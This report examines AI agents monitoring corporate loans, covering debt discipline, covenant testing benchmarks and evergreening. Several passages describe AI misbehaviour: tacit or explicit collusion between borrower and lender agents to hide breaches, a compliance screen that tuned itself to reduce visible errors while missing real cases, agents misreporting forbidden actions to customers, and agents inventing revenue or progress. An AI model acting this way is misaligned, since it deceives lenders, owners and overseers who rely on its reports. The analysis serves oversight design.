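# Collusion and monitoring failure when AI agents manage both the borrower and the lender

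## Debt as a check on managers, and who checks the lender

When a company borrows money, the lender has a reason to watch it. The lender collects interest on fixed dates, receives regular accounts, and can act if the company breaks a condition of the loan. Economists have long treated this as a restraint on managers, who mostly look after other people's money. The restraint depends on the lender monitoring the company and enforcing the loan's conditions, but the lender's staff also handle other people's money.

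Lenders now use AI for some of this monitoring, and a few experiments have had AI systems run small businesses. If AI ran both sides of a loan, one system (the borrower's agent) would manage the borrowing firm's finances and report to the lender. Another (the lender's agent) would monitor the loan and decide, or recommend, whether to enforce its terms. It is an open question whether debt would still restrain the firm. No known loan works this way yet, so any answer has to draw on economic theory, the record of human lenders, and experiments with AI agents in other settings.

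### Why debt restrains managers

The best-known argument that debt checks managers comes from the economist Michael Jensen. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls his work on conflicts between managers and shareholders the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, began with free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project expected to earn more than its capital costs. Shareholders would like that money back, but managers have reasons to keep it. A bigger firm gives them more to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a firm that rewards people by promotion needs new posts to promote them into.

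Managers who promise to pay the cash out as dividends can cut the dividend later. Debt makes the promise binding because lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay interest and principal. In Jensen's cleanest case, the firm borrows and immediately uses the money to buy back its own shares. It keeps no new cash and must now make debt payments with money its managers could otherwise have spent as they liked. If a firm borrows and keeps the proceeds, its managers have more money to waste for a while.

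Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The industry needed to shrink, but it kept exploring at returns below the cost of capital and bought businesses it did not understand, as when Mobil went into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. Jensen cited estimates that each dollar spent on exploration and development produced assets worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Takeovers and the threat of takeovers then forced the companies to take on debt and pay out the cash.

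This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Much of it is that share prices rose when firms swapped equity for debt, and Jensen accepted that the tax advantages of debt explain part of this. He also acknowledged that heavy debt raises the risk of a costly bankruptcy, and that a fast-growing firm with good projects and no spare cash gains little from the discipline of debt because it must keep raising money from investors anyway.

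An AI might have none of the human motives in Jensen's account, but it could still overinvest if its instructions reward size. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI the authority to double the company's revenue. A revenue target, like sales-linked pay, favours growth whether or not it is profitable. The threat of default is harder to apply to an AI. A human manager could lose a job and a reputation, but default matters to a borrower's agent only as far as its training or instructions make it matter.

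### One loan, from signing to repayment

Suppose a firm borrows 100 million for five years, with interest due every quarter. The contract contains covenants, which are conditions that give the lender rights to act if the firm breaches them. *Do Lenders Still Monitor?* (Tung 2021) describes the usual set. The firm must buy insurance and obey the law. It may not borrow much more, pay large dividends or sell major assets without the lender's consent. It must also keep certain financial ratios within limits. In this example, its debt may not exceed 4 times its annual earnings. The firm earns 30 million a year at signing, so the ratio starts at 3.3.

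The firm regularly sends the lender its financial statements and a compliance certificate, which states that it has met its covenants. Many loan agreements also require the borrower to keep its deposit accounts with the lending bank, so the bank can watch cash move in and out.

In the second year earnings fall to 22 while debt stays at 100. The ratio of debt to earnings is now 4.5, which breaks the covenant even though the firm hasn't missed a payment. Even at an interest rate of 10%, it would owe only 10 a year in interest. The limit is set to give warning when earnings fall to 25, while the business can still be saved.

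Whether a firm is in breach can depend on how the contract defines earnings. Many contracts allow "add-backs", upward adjustments for costs that should not recur. If this firm can add back 3 for closing a warehouse, its earnings become 25, the ratio is exactly 4.0, and the certificate shows no breach. According to Tung, add-backs can hide how indebted a firm is, but earnings tailored to the contract can also predict future cash flows better than standard accounting does.

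Without the add-back, the lender has three options. It may grant a waiver, often for a fee, agreeing not to use the rights that the breach gave it. It may ask for new terms, such as a higher interest rate, more collateral or a ban on dividends until the ratio recovers. Or it may enforce its rights, at the extreme by demanding immediate repayment of the whole 100. Guidance in ABF Journal, a commercial finance magazine, recommends that lenders promptly give written notice of the breach and ask for the borrower's plan to fix it. A lender that delays enforcing its rights may accidentally waive them.

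Lenders rarely take the most extreme action open to them. Tung reports that, in a random sample of 500 firms that had disclosed a first violation, 63% of violations ended in a waiver with no further action, 24% in reduced credit, 15% in a higher interest rate and 7% in a demand for more collateral, with some firms facing more than one of these. But violations do change how firms behave. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) found that, in a large sample of US public companies, more chief executives left after a violation, acquisitions and capital spending fell, and debt dropped sharply. Jensen would have wanted roughly these changes in a firm that was wasting cash.

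If earnings recover, the firm in the example keeps paying interest and repays or refinances the 100 at the end of year five. Some loans have no covenant requiring the borrower to keep its financial ratios within limits. By about 2018, this was true of around 85% of new leveraged loans, which are riskier loans to companies below investment grade. Tung argues that this looks worse than it is, because the same deals usually include a bank-held loan that does have such a covenant.

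### Who monitors the monitor

Monitoring a borrower costs money, and most people whose savings fund loans could never do it themselves. Douglas Diamond's 1984 theory of banks as delegated monitors starts from this problem. The theory is part of the work for which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) gave him a share of that year's economics prize. Diamond (1996) reworked it as a numerical example in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*.

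A firm needs $1 million, and 10,000 investors have $100 each. The project will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, but only the borrower sees which. Checking would cost each investor $200, or $2 million in all, so nobody checks. Under the best remaining contract, the investors liquidate the firm unless the borrower pays a fixed sum. Liquidation yields nothing for anyone in this example. To expect a 5% return, the investors must ask for $1.3125 million, because 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05. With probability 0.2, the borrower has only $1 million, cannot pay, and loses the firm, so the expected waste is $200,000.

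A lender who could see the result would accept $1 million when the borrower had no more and insist on full payment otherwise. The whole value of monitoring in the example, that same $200,000, comes from knowing when to accept less than full payment.

One banker could do the checking on everyone's behalf for $200. The investors, now depositors, cannot see whether the banker checks or what the checks turn up, so they have swapped one hidden party for another. Diamond writes the condition for delegation to pay as

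K + D ≤ min [S, m × K]

where K is the cost of monitoring once, D the cost of giving the monitor good incentives, S the saving that monitoring brings, and m the number of lenders who would otherwise each have to do it.

He keeps D low by putting the banker in the same position as the borrower. The bank owes its depositors a fixed sum, and they close it if it pays less. With a single loan this achieves nothing, since the bank fails whenever its borrower falls short. With two independent loans, both fall short only 4% of the time. In another 32% of cases exactly one does, and a banker who has been monitoring can collect $1 million from the weak borrower and still pay the depositors in full. The banker gains from monitoring only in those cases. That gain covers the cost of monitoring once the bank charges 18.875% on its loans, compared with the 31.25% that the borrower would pay without a bank.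 Adding more independent loans lowers the rate further, towards about 6.3%.

Diamond called that limit too strong, because real borrowers tend to get into trouble together. Monitoring also weakens when a banker expects the bank to fail, because the banker then has nothing left to gain from it. Diamond also allows for collusion. One reason he gives for liquidating the borrowers' assets when a bank cannot pay its depositors is to make sure that the banker and borrowers have not shared out the depositors' money between them.

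Diamond's banker keeps whatever is left after paying depositors, but a salaried loan officer does not, and neither would a lender's AI agent. The threat of closure disciplines the lender as a whole, but it affects the system that reads the certificates only through whatever targets the lender has set for it.

### The chain of delegation

There are now four parties in a chain. The firm's owners, its shareholders, entrust their money to the borrower's agent, which reports to the lender's agent. The lender's agent acts for the lender's owners, who here include its shareholders and its depositors or, in a private credit fund, its investors.

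By Jensen's argument, the firm's shareholders benefit from a lender that enforces its covenants, but they have no say over the lender's agent and may never learn of a breach that it let pass. Depositors know even less about individual loans. Only the two agents see both the firm's figures and the lender's response to them, so if both benefit from a quarter with no reported problems, bad news might never reach the shareholders or depositors.

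Several lenders often share a large loan, and one of them, the lead arranger, deals with the borrower on behalf of them all. Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2022), in *Lender Forbearance*, point out that the lead arranger can also decide whether to tell the other lenders about a breach.

### Three failures that look alike

If the lender to the firm with the ratio of 4.5 has done nothing after half a year, several quite different sequences of events could have produced the same record.

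The two agents may have colluded explicitly, agreeing to act against the interests of those they serve. For example, the borrower's agent might offer to bring the lender the borrower's next refinancing if the lender's agent accepts a doubtful add-back.

The two agents may also have reached the same outcome without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion and which leaves no messages for an auditor to find. For example, the lender's agent might score well when loans renew smoothly, and learn that lenient treatment leads to smooth renewals. The borrower's agent might learn that renewing on time, with thin reports, brings lenient treatment, so each agent's behaviour rewards the other's.

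The lender's agent may also have missed the breach by mistake, perhaps because it misread the contract's definition of earnings or accepted a false certificate. Monitoring failure is the general term for a breach or decline that the lender's agent misses or does not report, whether through collusion or ordinary error.

Even when humans do the lending, it is hard to tell why a lender did not enforce a covenant. Bird and colleagues compared borrowers just above and just below their covenant limits, using 5,171 loan packages from 1996 to 2008, and estimated that lenders enforced only about 11% of breaches. This is well below the share of violations that were penalized in Tung's sample, because that sample started with violations that firms had disclosed, whereas Bird and colleagues calculated breaches from the accounts. They warn that the exact figure is uncertain because contracts define earnings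 differently. We cannot tell from the enforcement rate alone whether, in the other cases, the lead arranger waived the breach openly, failed to notice it, or noticed it and kept quiet.

The history matters because the remedies differ. Reading the agents' messages may expose a deal, and better data may cure an error, but neither does much to correct habits that two agents have learned from each other. One way to detect such habits is to change one agent's behaviour and watch how the other responds. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of AI traders in a simulated market, bases its conclusions about punishment on such tests. Asking what the agents intended is less promising. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that it may be impossible to attribute intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI agent.

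Forbearance, a lender's choice not to collect or enforce what it is owed, sometimes leaves everyone better off. If a forced sale of the firm would raise 60, and the firm will very probably repay its 100 once a bad year is over, then the lender's owners and the firm's owners should both want the lender to grant a waiver. The same waiver would be harmful if it were part of a pattern of evergreening, where a lender keeps giving a failing borrower new or cheaper credit so that its old loans do not fail. It would also be harmful if the firm had counted on leniency all along and spent accordingly, a problem economists call the soft budget constraint. To tell whether a waiver was harmful, one has to know what the lender's agent knew when it granted the waiver and what the alternative was worth.

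### How much of this exists

AI agents managing both the borrower and the lender is a projection, but AI use is further along on the lender's side. The National Law Review's *AI in Private Credit* (2026) reports that private credit funds increasingly use AI to identify covenant risks, and *Private credit’s newest analyst works nights, not deals* (Raman Jones, 2026) describes fund managers using it for the manual work of monitoring borrowers. According to The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), such tools may already influence how often a lender checks on a borrower and how it handles a troubled loan, though a human credit committee still meets.

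Most examples on the borrower's side are experiments. Bank of Bots, a US company, has announced that, after a human operator passed the identity checks, an AI agent applied for, signed and received a loan, which it will repay on its own. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes a credit decision based on the agent's payment record and mentions no covenants to enforce or waive. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. None earned any revenue, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

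That last result matters for covenants, because an unpaid invoice can count as earnings until somebody checks it. The journalist Evan Ratliff had similar trouble with HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed almost entirely with AI agents. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, recounts that the agent serving as chief technology officer reported a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Ratliff estimated that his agents invented about a tenth of what they told him. They stored these inventions in memory and later repeated them as fact. A lender could not safely rely on a compliance certificate from such an agent without checking it against the firm's bank account.

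## How AI systems check covenants, and how well

Lenders compare certificates with bank accounts as part of a routine they repeat throughout a loan. Maintenance covenants are conditions that a borrower must meet at regular intervals, usually every quarter. According to *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers* (2026), the vast majority of private credit deals still include them. A fund that tests three ratios for each of 200 borrowers would run 600 tests every quarter, so funds understandably want to automate them.

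### From the borrower's accounts to a waiver

The routine has six steps, from collecting the borrower's figures to deciding whether to waive a breach. The firm in the earlier example owes 100 million. Its debt may not exceed 4 times its annual earnings, which have fallen to 22 million.

The lender's software first turns financial statements, compliance certificates and payment notices, which arrive in many layouts, into a table of figures. Alkymi (2026) sells private credit lenders a product that extracts loan balances, interest rates, payment events and covenant ratios. The product has controls for human review, but Alkymi also advertises it as a way to handle more borrowers without hiring more people, so staff are unlikely to reread every document.

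A missed debt is a particular danger here. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026) measured how well open AI models could extract figures from US companies' annual reports. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. One fairly small model scored 83% on cash, which usually appears in tables, but only 34% on short-term debt and 28% on credit facilities, which companies tend to describe in dense legal paragraphs. A model five times larger scored 42% on credit facilities. Stronger models exist, but lenders have a reason to prefer small ones that run on their own computers, because borrowers' data is confidential. If the software overlooked 15 million of the example firm's borrowing, it would calculate a ratio of 3.9 and miss the breach.

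The software must also turn the covenant's definitions in the loan contract into a rule that a computer can apply, including what counts as debt, what counts as earnings, what the limit is and when it changes. If the software misreads which add-backs the contract allows, it may report a breach that does not exist or miss a real one. The lender needs to do this only once per loan, so a lawyer can reasonably check the result, but any error the lawyer misses will affect every later quarter's check.

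The system then recomputes the ratio and compares it with the limit, which is simple arithmetic. The result shows whether the firm complies and how much headroom it has, meaning its distance from the limit. When the example firm signed its loan, its earnings could have fallen by 17%, or its debt could have risen by 20 million, before it broke the covenant. This step needs no human judgment unless figures are missing. Recomputing the ratio from the financial statements will expose a false calculation on the certificate, but not invented revenue, which the lender can catch only by checking the bank account.

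In the fifth step, the software alerts an analyst when a borrower comes too close to the limit. Someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice can drift. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a compliance screen in a credit process, using simple rules in place of language models. Staff reviewed every case that the screen flagged but only 5% of those that it cleared, so they saw nearly all its false alarms and few of its misses. A rule change then made the screen flag too many cases, and the system tried out changes to itself. When it kept any change that reduced the visible errors, false alarms fell, but in 49 of 90 runs the screen ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs, it missed almost 80% on average. When every change first had to pass a test on past cases, relabelled under the new rule, the system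 adopted no harmful changes.

Covenant alerts have the same imbalance, because an analyst sees every false alarm, while a missed breach may stay hidden until the borrower fails to pay. A lender that tunes its software to save analysts' time could therefore weaken its monitoring without meaning to.

The last step is to decide whether to grant a waiver, set new terms or enforce. A credit committee or senior lender normally makes this decision, based on the breach, the borrower's explanation, plan and forecasts, and an estimate of what the lender would recover by enforcing. They have to judge whether the firm's finances will improve. The software still influences the decision through the cases it puts forward and the way it summarises them. If it never raises an alert, the committee never discusses the breach, and the borrower can carry on as if it had received a waiver.

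### How far lenders have gone

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 196 firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the 2024 survey had different questions and respondents. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out.

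Firms do not expect this to change quickly. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments. Ten firms accounted for 62% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important.

The survey gives some reason to worry about how well firms monitor these systems. More firms controlled data risks before launch than monitored and reviewed their systems afterwards. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important systems, and 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for these systems. Three companies accounted for 54% of reported relationships with AI model providers, so a lender and a borrower might depend on the same model.

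All these figures cover financial firms in general. A firm that uses AI only to write code counts as an adopter, so the figures don't measure how many lenders use AI to test covenants.

Euro area supervisors have looked more closely at credit. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported that the share of large banks using AI for credit scoring, or estimating how likely a borrower is to default, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. They also held workshops with 13 of the banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, a much older technique than language models, and reported that people could intervene in high-risk decisions. None let a model keep learning after deployment, so a model could not become more lenient through its dealings with borrowers, at least until the bank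 retrained it. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

Banks' own risk departments partly explain the slow pace. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from regulated firms described these departments as cautious. Several said the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, could not continue in its current form as agents spread. They also questioned whether keeping a "human in the loop" would remain workable.

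Trade reporting on private credit funds suggests the same, but gives no percentages. Mergers & Acquisitions' *2026 M&A Private Credit Study* (2026) describes managers adopting AI in underwriting and portfolio management while keeping human judgment central to lending. The National Law Review advises funds to have people meaningfully review AI credit assessments and to record what part automated analysis plays in approving loans. This advice doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the assessments.

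There is much less evidence about borrowers. The National Law Review's discussion of borrowers' use of AI is about whether a lender can evaluate a business that depends on the technology, not who prepares the accounts. The supervisors' surveys cover financial firms, so they do not show how many other companies use AI to compile the figures they send to lenders. In October 2026, UK regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents that buy things and deal with businesses for their users. According to Legal 500's summary, an organisation that deploys an agent keeps its full legal responsibilities however autonomous the agent is. Presumably a company could not excuse a false certificate by blaming its agent, though the statement was not about corporate loans. Apart from the small experiments described earlier, there is little evidence about AI that manages a firm's finances.

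### A test on real covenants

In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) ran the most direct test of covenant checking. They took 143 covenants from loan agreements that US companies had filed with the securities regulator and constructed 1,064 compliance certificates for them. Some certificates put the borrower 1% or 5% beyond its limit, and others put it 1%, 5% or 20% within it. AI models then had to determine whether the borrower complied, how far its earnings could fall before a breach and how much more it could borrow.

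The weakest open model answered 24.1% of the questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, answered 97.0%. Some models did much worse on the cases that matter most to a lender. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) scored 94.6% when the borrower had 20% headroom but 52.2% when the borrower was in breach. Much of the drop came from miscalculating the size of the breach, but the model also failed to report about one breach in six. A model a tenth of the size failed to report about one in four. These are monitoring failures as this report defines them, and they happened even though no borrower was trying to hide anything.

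Hall and Eiers then had a small model translate each covenant once into a logical formula, which a conventional program called a solver applied to each certificate. They trained the model using the limits written into the covenants. If a contract caps debt at 3.0 times earnings, a correct formula must accept ratios of 2.94 and 3.0 and reject 3.06, and the solver can check this without a human-written answer. The small model's accuracy rose from 64.8% when it answered each question directly to 94.8% with this method, and it did about equally well on breaches and on safe borrowers.

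The formulas can also check another model's work. They caught at least 98% of the errors that the open models made and 95.6% of those that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made, but wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. This suggests that the lender's agent should use a language model to read the contract and ordinary software to do the sums.

Testing a formula on examples does not prove it right, however. Of 397 formulas that gave the correct answer on every certificate in the benchmark, the solver proved that 50 would give wrong answers on other certificates, nearly always because they applied a covenant before it took effect. Comparing two separately trained models helps find such errors. The two produced equivalent formulas for 132 of the 143 covenants, and where they disagreed accuracy was only 38.4%, so an analyst would know which formulas to check. But 19 of those 132 formulas were still wrong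 for some certificates. The two models had started from the same partly trained model, so they could make the same mistakes.

The benchmark is also easier than real monitoring. Each certificate gives earnings as a single figure, so the models never had to decide whether the cost of closing a warehouse could be added back. Many real disputes would begin with decisions like that. Two AI models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the answer key, and Hall and Eiers kept only covenants that both had interpreted identically. This excludes the most ambiguous clauses and may inflate Claude's score. The certificates were all accurate by design, so the test cannot show whether an AI would notice a false one.

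### Evidence from loan applications and customer requests

Other tests cover loan origination, which means assessing an application and making the loan, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring. The documents and skills overlap, but an origination check happens once, before the lender has money at stake. A monitor deals with the same borrower repeatedly and may have reasons to want a problem to stay hidden.

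Models fell furthest short of lenders' needs in mortgages. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 questions that loan officers ask in practice, such as which deposits in an account are unusually large. Each question has four cases, for 188 in all. Each case includes 60 days of bank transactions, and the answer is usually a yes or no, or a list of transactions or accounts. The transactions are artificial, but their statistics match those of 300 real applicants' bank statements.

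Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the closed models, with an F1 score of 80.8%. It scored 97.0% on yes-or-no questions but 72.2% on questions that asked for a list of transactions. It included at least one transaction that did not belong on 36.7% of the list questions, but never omitted one that did. Toles and colleagues therefore had the models rate their confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and discarded every transaction rated below 5. This raised Gemini's overall score to 83.6%, but Gemini then omitted a relevant transaction on 3.3% of the list questions.

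In a review of 36 wrong answers by Gemini, a third came from misunderstanding what a transaction was, and more than a quarter from failing to match amounts between documents. In one case, the model accepted rent payments that added up to more than the applicant had declared. A lender using bank data to check a borrower's accounts would also need to match amounts, comparing reported revenue with payments received.

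These errors were also systematic. When Gemini got one version of a question wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong as when it had answered the first correctly. Asking the same model twice would therefore catch few of its mistakes. Some errors were tied to the depositor's name. When asked which deposits might come from abroad, the seven models flagged 74.0% of deposits from people and companies with non-English names and 15.7% of deposits from those with English names. A lender's agent that did this would treat some borrowers' ordinary customers as suspicious.

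Results look somewhat better for corporate loans, but there is very little evidence. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The prototype extracted 36 rules from a 50-page lending policy and checked 11 real applications against each rule. It flagged 11 of the 13 departures from policy that the bank already knew about and that staff had to declare. It also found problems that human reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

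One of the prototype's two misses concerned covenants. It should have flagged the application because the new loan had none, but the document ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to. The same confusion could easily arise during monitoring when a firm has several loans from one lender. Voboril reports that the prototype tended to flag too much rather than too little, but did not have experts review all its findings, so the overall false-alarm rate is unknown.

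A lender's agent that could record a waiver or release funds might also do so when it shouldn't, or refuse when it should. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models as customer service agents in a simulated retail bank, with rules on matters such as refunds and the right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Each model ran in five versions of the harness, the surrounding software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and whether anything checks its actions. Across 3,120 conversations, Huyut counted a case as correct if the agent neither did something forbidden nor refused something it should have done.

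One model's accuracy depended on its harness, the software used to run it. The model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the relevant policy, its worst result, and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, its best. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference, and the evidence that the effect varies between models falls just short of statistical significance. Even so, a lender that has tested a model in one harness cannot assume that the result will hold in another. US supervisory guidance on validating models, revised in April 2026, does not address this problem because it excludes generative and agentic AI.

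The reviewer reduced forbidden actions across all the models from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%. On the 14-day rule, however, the agents got only about two-thirds of cases right with or without the reviewer, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way they did. Dates are a clear weak point for covenant monitoring, given this result and the premature covenants in Hall and Eiers's test. Loan contracts set deadlines for certificates and often tighten limits on fixed days. Huyut recommends leaving date calculations to ordinary code, and notes that stronger models, or models allowed to reason before answering, might not need the help.

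In 26% of the cases where an agent did something forbidden, it told the customer it had not. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. The 26% figure is uncertain because AI judges identified the denials, and the customers' scripted follow-up questions may have encouraged the agents to make them. But if a lender's agent behaved this way, it could firmly refuse a waiver in its messages to the borrower while the loan system recorded one. An owner or auditor would have to read the record of the agent's actions as well as its messages.

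### AI and the stability of banks

All these tests measure performance on a task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking*, Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether banks become safer as they adopt AI. They followed 35 listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024, and their main analysis used 227 observations, each covering one bank in one year.

Their measure of safety is the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its profits usually vary:

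Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank's equity is 9% of its assets, and its annual return on assets is 1% and typically varies by 0.05 percentage points. Its Z-score is (1 + 9) ÷ 0.05 = 200, meaning that its return would have to fall by 200 times its usual variation to wipe out its equity. A higher score means a safer bank.

Drăgan and colleagues found that when a bank's AI intensity rose by one standard deviation, its Z-score was about 22% lower the next year, which would take the bank in the example from 200 to 156. They compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected all banks in a given year and for differences in size, capital, bad loans and funding. Profits became more volatile and somewhat lower, while equity hardly changed. The link was stronger in banks that relied heavily on borrowing from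 other banks and weaker in those with more liquid assets.

The main difficulty is what "AI intensity" means. The index counts keywords in banks' annual reports, giving equal weight to AI, cloud computing and big data, so two-thirds of it concerns technologies that a bank may use without AI. A bank that moved its payroll to the cloud and wrote about it at length would score higher. A bank under pressure might also talk more about technology to reassure investors. Drăgan and colleagues partly address these problems by replacing the word counts with the value of banks' AI investments, which gave a similar result, but they do not claim to have fully established cause and effect.

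Even if AI did make these banks riskier, the cause might not be monitoring, since AI could have led them to lend faster or compete harder on price. Most of the period also came before banks had AI agents based on language models. However, Drăgan and colleagues cite work by Rauf on US banks, which found that banks adopting AI made more mortgage loans to riskier borrowers and charged them higher rates, but did not end up with more bad loans.

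## Why lenders keep bad borrowers alive

A lender's agent could read every certificate correctly, notice every breach and still let a failing borrower carry on. Human bankers have often done this, sometimes for years, by evergreening, which means lending the borrower more to keep its old loans from defaulting. They may do so knowing exactly how bad the borrower's condition is, and without colluding with its managers, simply because they have already lent it too much to want it to fail.

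### A loss-making loan that pays

Suppose the firm in the earlier example keeps losing money until it is about to default. When it and the bank discuss new credit, it already owes the bank 100 million, which is called its legacy debt. If it defaults now, the bank will recover 40 million. A new loan would keep the firm going, but only at an interest rate so low that the bank would lose 5 million on the loan. With that loan, the firm has a 70% chance of repaying the 100 million in full. Otherwise it fails later, and the bank still recovers 40 million.

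If the bank makes the loan, it can expect to collect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 million of its legacy debt. After the loss of 5 million, rolling over is worth 77 million, compared with 40 million if the bank lets the firm default. The bank gives up 5 million for a chance to recover another 60 million, so it comes out ahead whenever the chance of full repayment is above about 8%.

A bank that had never lent to the firm would refuse to fund the rescue, even with the same information, because it would face only the loss of 5 million. Most lenders would also refuse if the old debt were split among many of them. If 100 lenders had each lent the firm 1 million, the rescue would raise each one's expected recovery by 0.42 million, and none of them would pay 5 million for that.

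### The bank's choice in a formal model

*Evergreening* (Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez, 2023) models this idea. A firm starts with productivity z and legacy debt b, all owed to one bank. The bank offers a price Q for new debt, which is the amount the firm receives today for each dollar it promises to repay next period. A higher price means a lower interest rate, and a price of 0.98 corresponds to a rate of about 2%.

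The firm then decides whether to carry on. If it does, it repays b, takes on new debt d, invests k and produces output next period. In slightly simplified notation, carrying on is worth

V = Q × d − b − k + F × (z × k^α − d)

to the firm. F is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on next period's money relative to this period's. The exponent α is also between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar of investment produces less than the one before. New debt cannot exceed a fixed proportion of investment. Defaulting is worth zero, so the firm defaults if V is negative. Legacy debt lowers V and cheap credit raises it, so each firm has a minimum price below which it will give up. That minimum is higher for firms that owe more or produce less.

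In the simplest version, the bank recovers nothing from a default. If the firm survives, the bank's payoff is

W = b + (L − Q) × d

where L is the bank's own discount factor and also the price that competing lenders would offer. The first term is the legacy debt, which the bank gets back. The second is its profit or loss on the new loan. If the bank pays more than L, it loses money on the new loan, but it will accept a loss of anything up to b. A lender with no legacy debt would never pay more than L.

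The bank therefore offers the lowest price that keeps the firm alive, as long as the rescue costs less than the legacy debt it saves. What happens depends on how much the firm already owes:

- **Normal funding.** A firm with little legacy debt survives at the market price, so the bank charges it the market rate.
- **Evergreening.** A firm with more legacy debt would default at the market price, so the bank offers just enough of a discount to prevent that. In this range, firms that owe more or produce less get cheaper loans.
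- **Liquidation.** A firm with still more debt would cost more to rescue than the bank could recover, so the bank lets it fail.

The middle range can be wide. At the value of α used in the model's charts, its upper limit is about 1.76 times its lower limit. If a firm could borrow on normal terms until it owed 100, its bank would rescue it at debts between 100 and about 176. The range would be narrower if the bank could recover something from a default.

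The model assumes full information, so the bank knows the firm's debt and productivity and exactly how cheap the new loan must be to prevent default. Most earlier theories of evergreening relied on a bank that was badly informed, short of capital or trying to delay reporting its losses. This model requires none of those conditions, so better monitoring alone would not remove the bank's motive. Better monitoring might even make evergreening easier, because a bank that misjudges when the firm would default could offer terms that are not generous enough to prevent it, or more generous than necessary.

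The appendix shows that a bank able to forgive part of the legacy debt and then lend at the market rate would always do at least as well as by evergreening, which is a problem for the theory. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues answer that forgiveness would leave distressed firms with less debt and the same interest rates as other firms, which is not what they find in US data. They add that restructuring may have costs that the model leaves out. One such cost could be that the bank has to report forgiven debt as a loss at once, whereas the cost of a new loan at a low rate is easier to overlook.

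### US banks in a growing economy

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues tested whether banks behave this way, using data on large US banks from late 2014 to the end of 2019. The banks were well capitalised and the economy was growing, so a banking crisis cannot explain the results. The data, which the Federal Reserve collects for its stress tests, cover business loans of more than $1 million and include each bank's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default in the next year. The researchers counted a firm as distressed if its banks' estimates averaged 3.89% or more, which was true of the riskiest tenth of firms.

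The main test compared how different banks treated the same firm at the same time. A firm in trouble may want more credit from all its banks, and this comparison removes any change in demand that they share. Banks that held more of a firm's debt tended to increase their lending to it by less than its other banks did when the firm was healthy, but by more when it was distressed. Credit growth over two quarters was about 46% higher, and the interest rate nearly one percentage point lower, for a distressed firm borrowing from a lender that held all its debt than for a healthy firm borrowing from a lender that held none.

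Part of the 46% reflects the opposite pattern among healthy firms. Among a distressed firm's own lenders, the same estimates imply that a bank holding all the firm's debt would increase credit by about 24% more than a bank holding none, and would charge an interest rate about three-quarters of a percentage point lower. The 46% and 24% figures both compare extremes, since every firm in this test borrowed from several banks. Only 539 of the 8,647 observations are of distressed firms.

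The fall in interest rates is the most persuasive evidence. If the lending were driven by extra demand from distressed firms turning to their main banks for help, those banks should have been able to charge more. The results also held when Faria-e-Castro and colleagues accounted for differences in the banks' capital.

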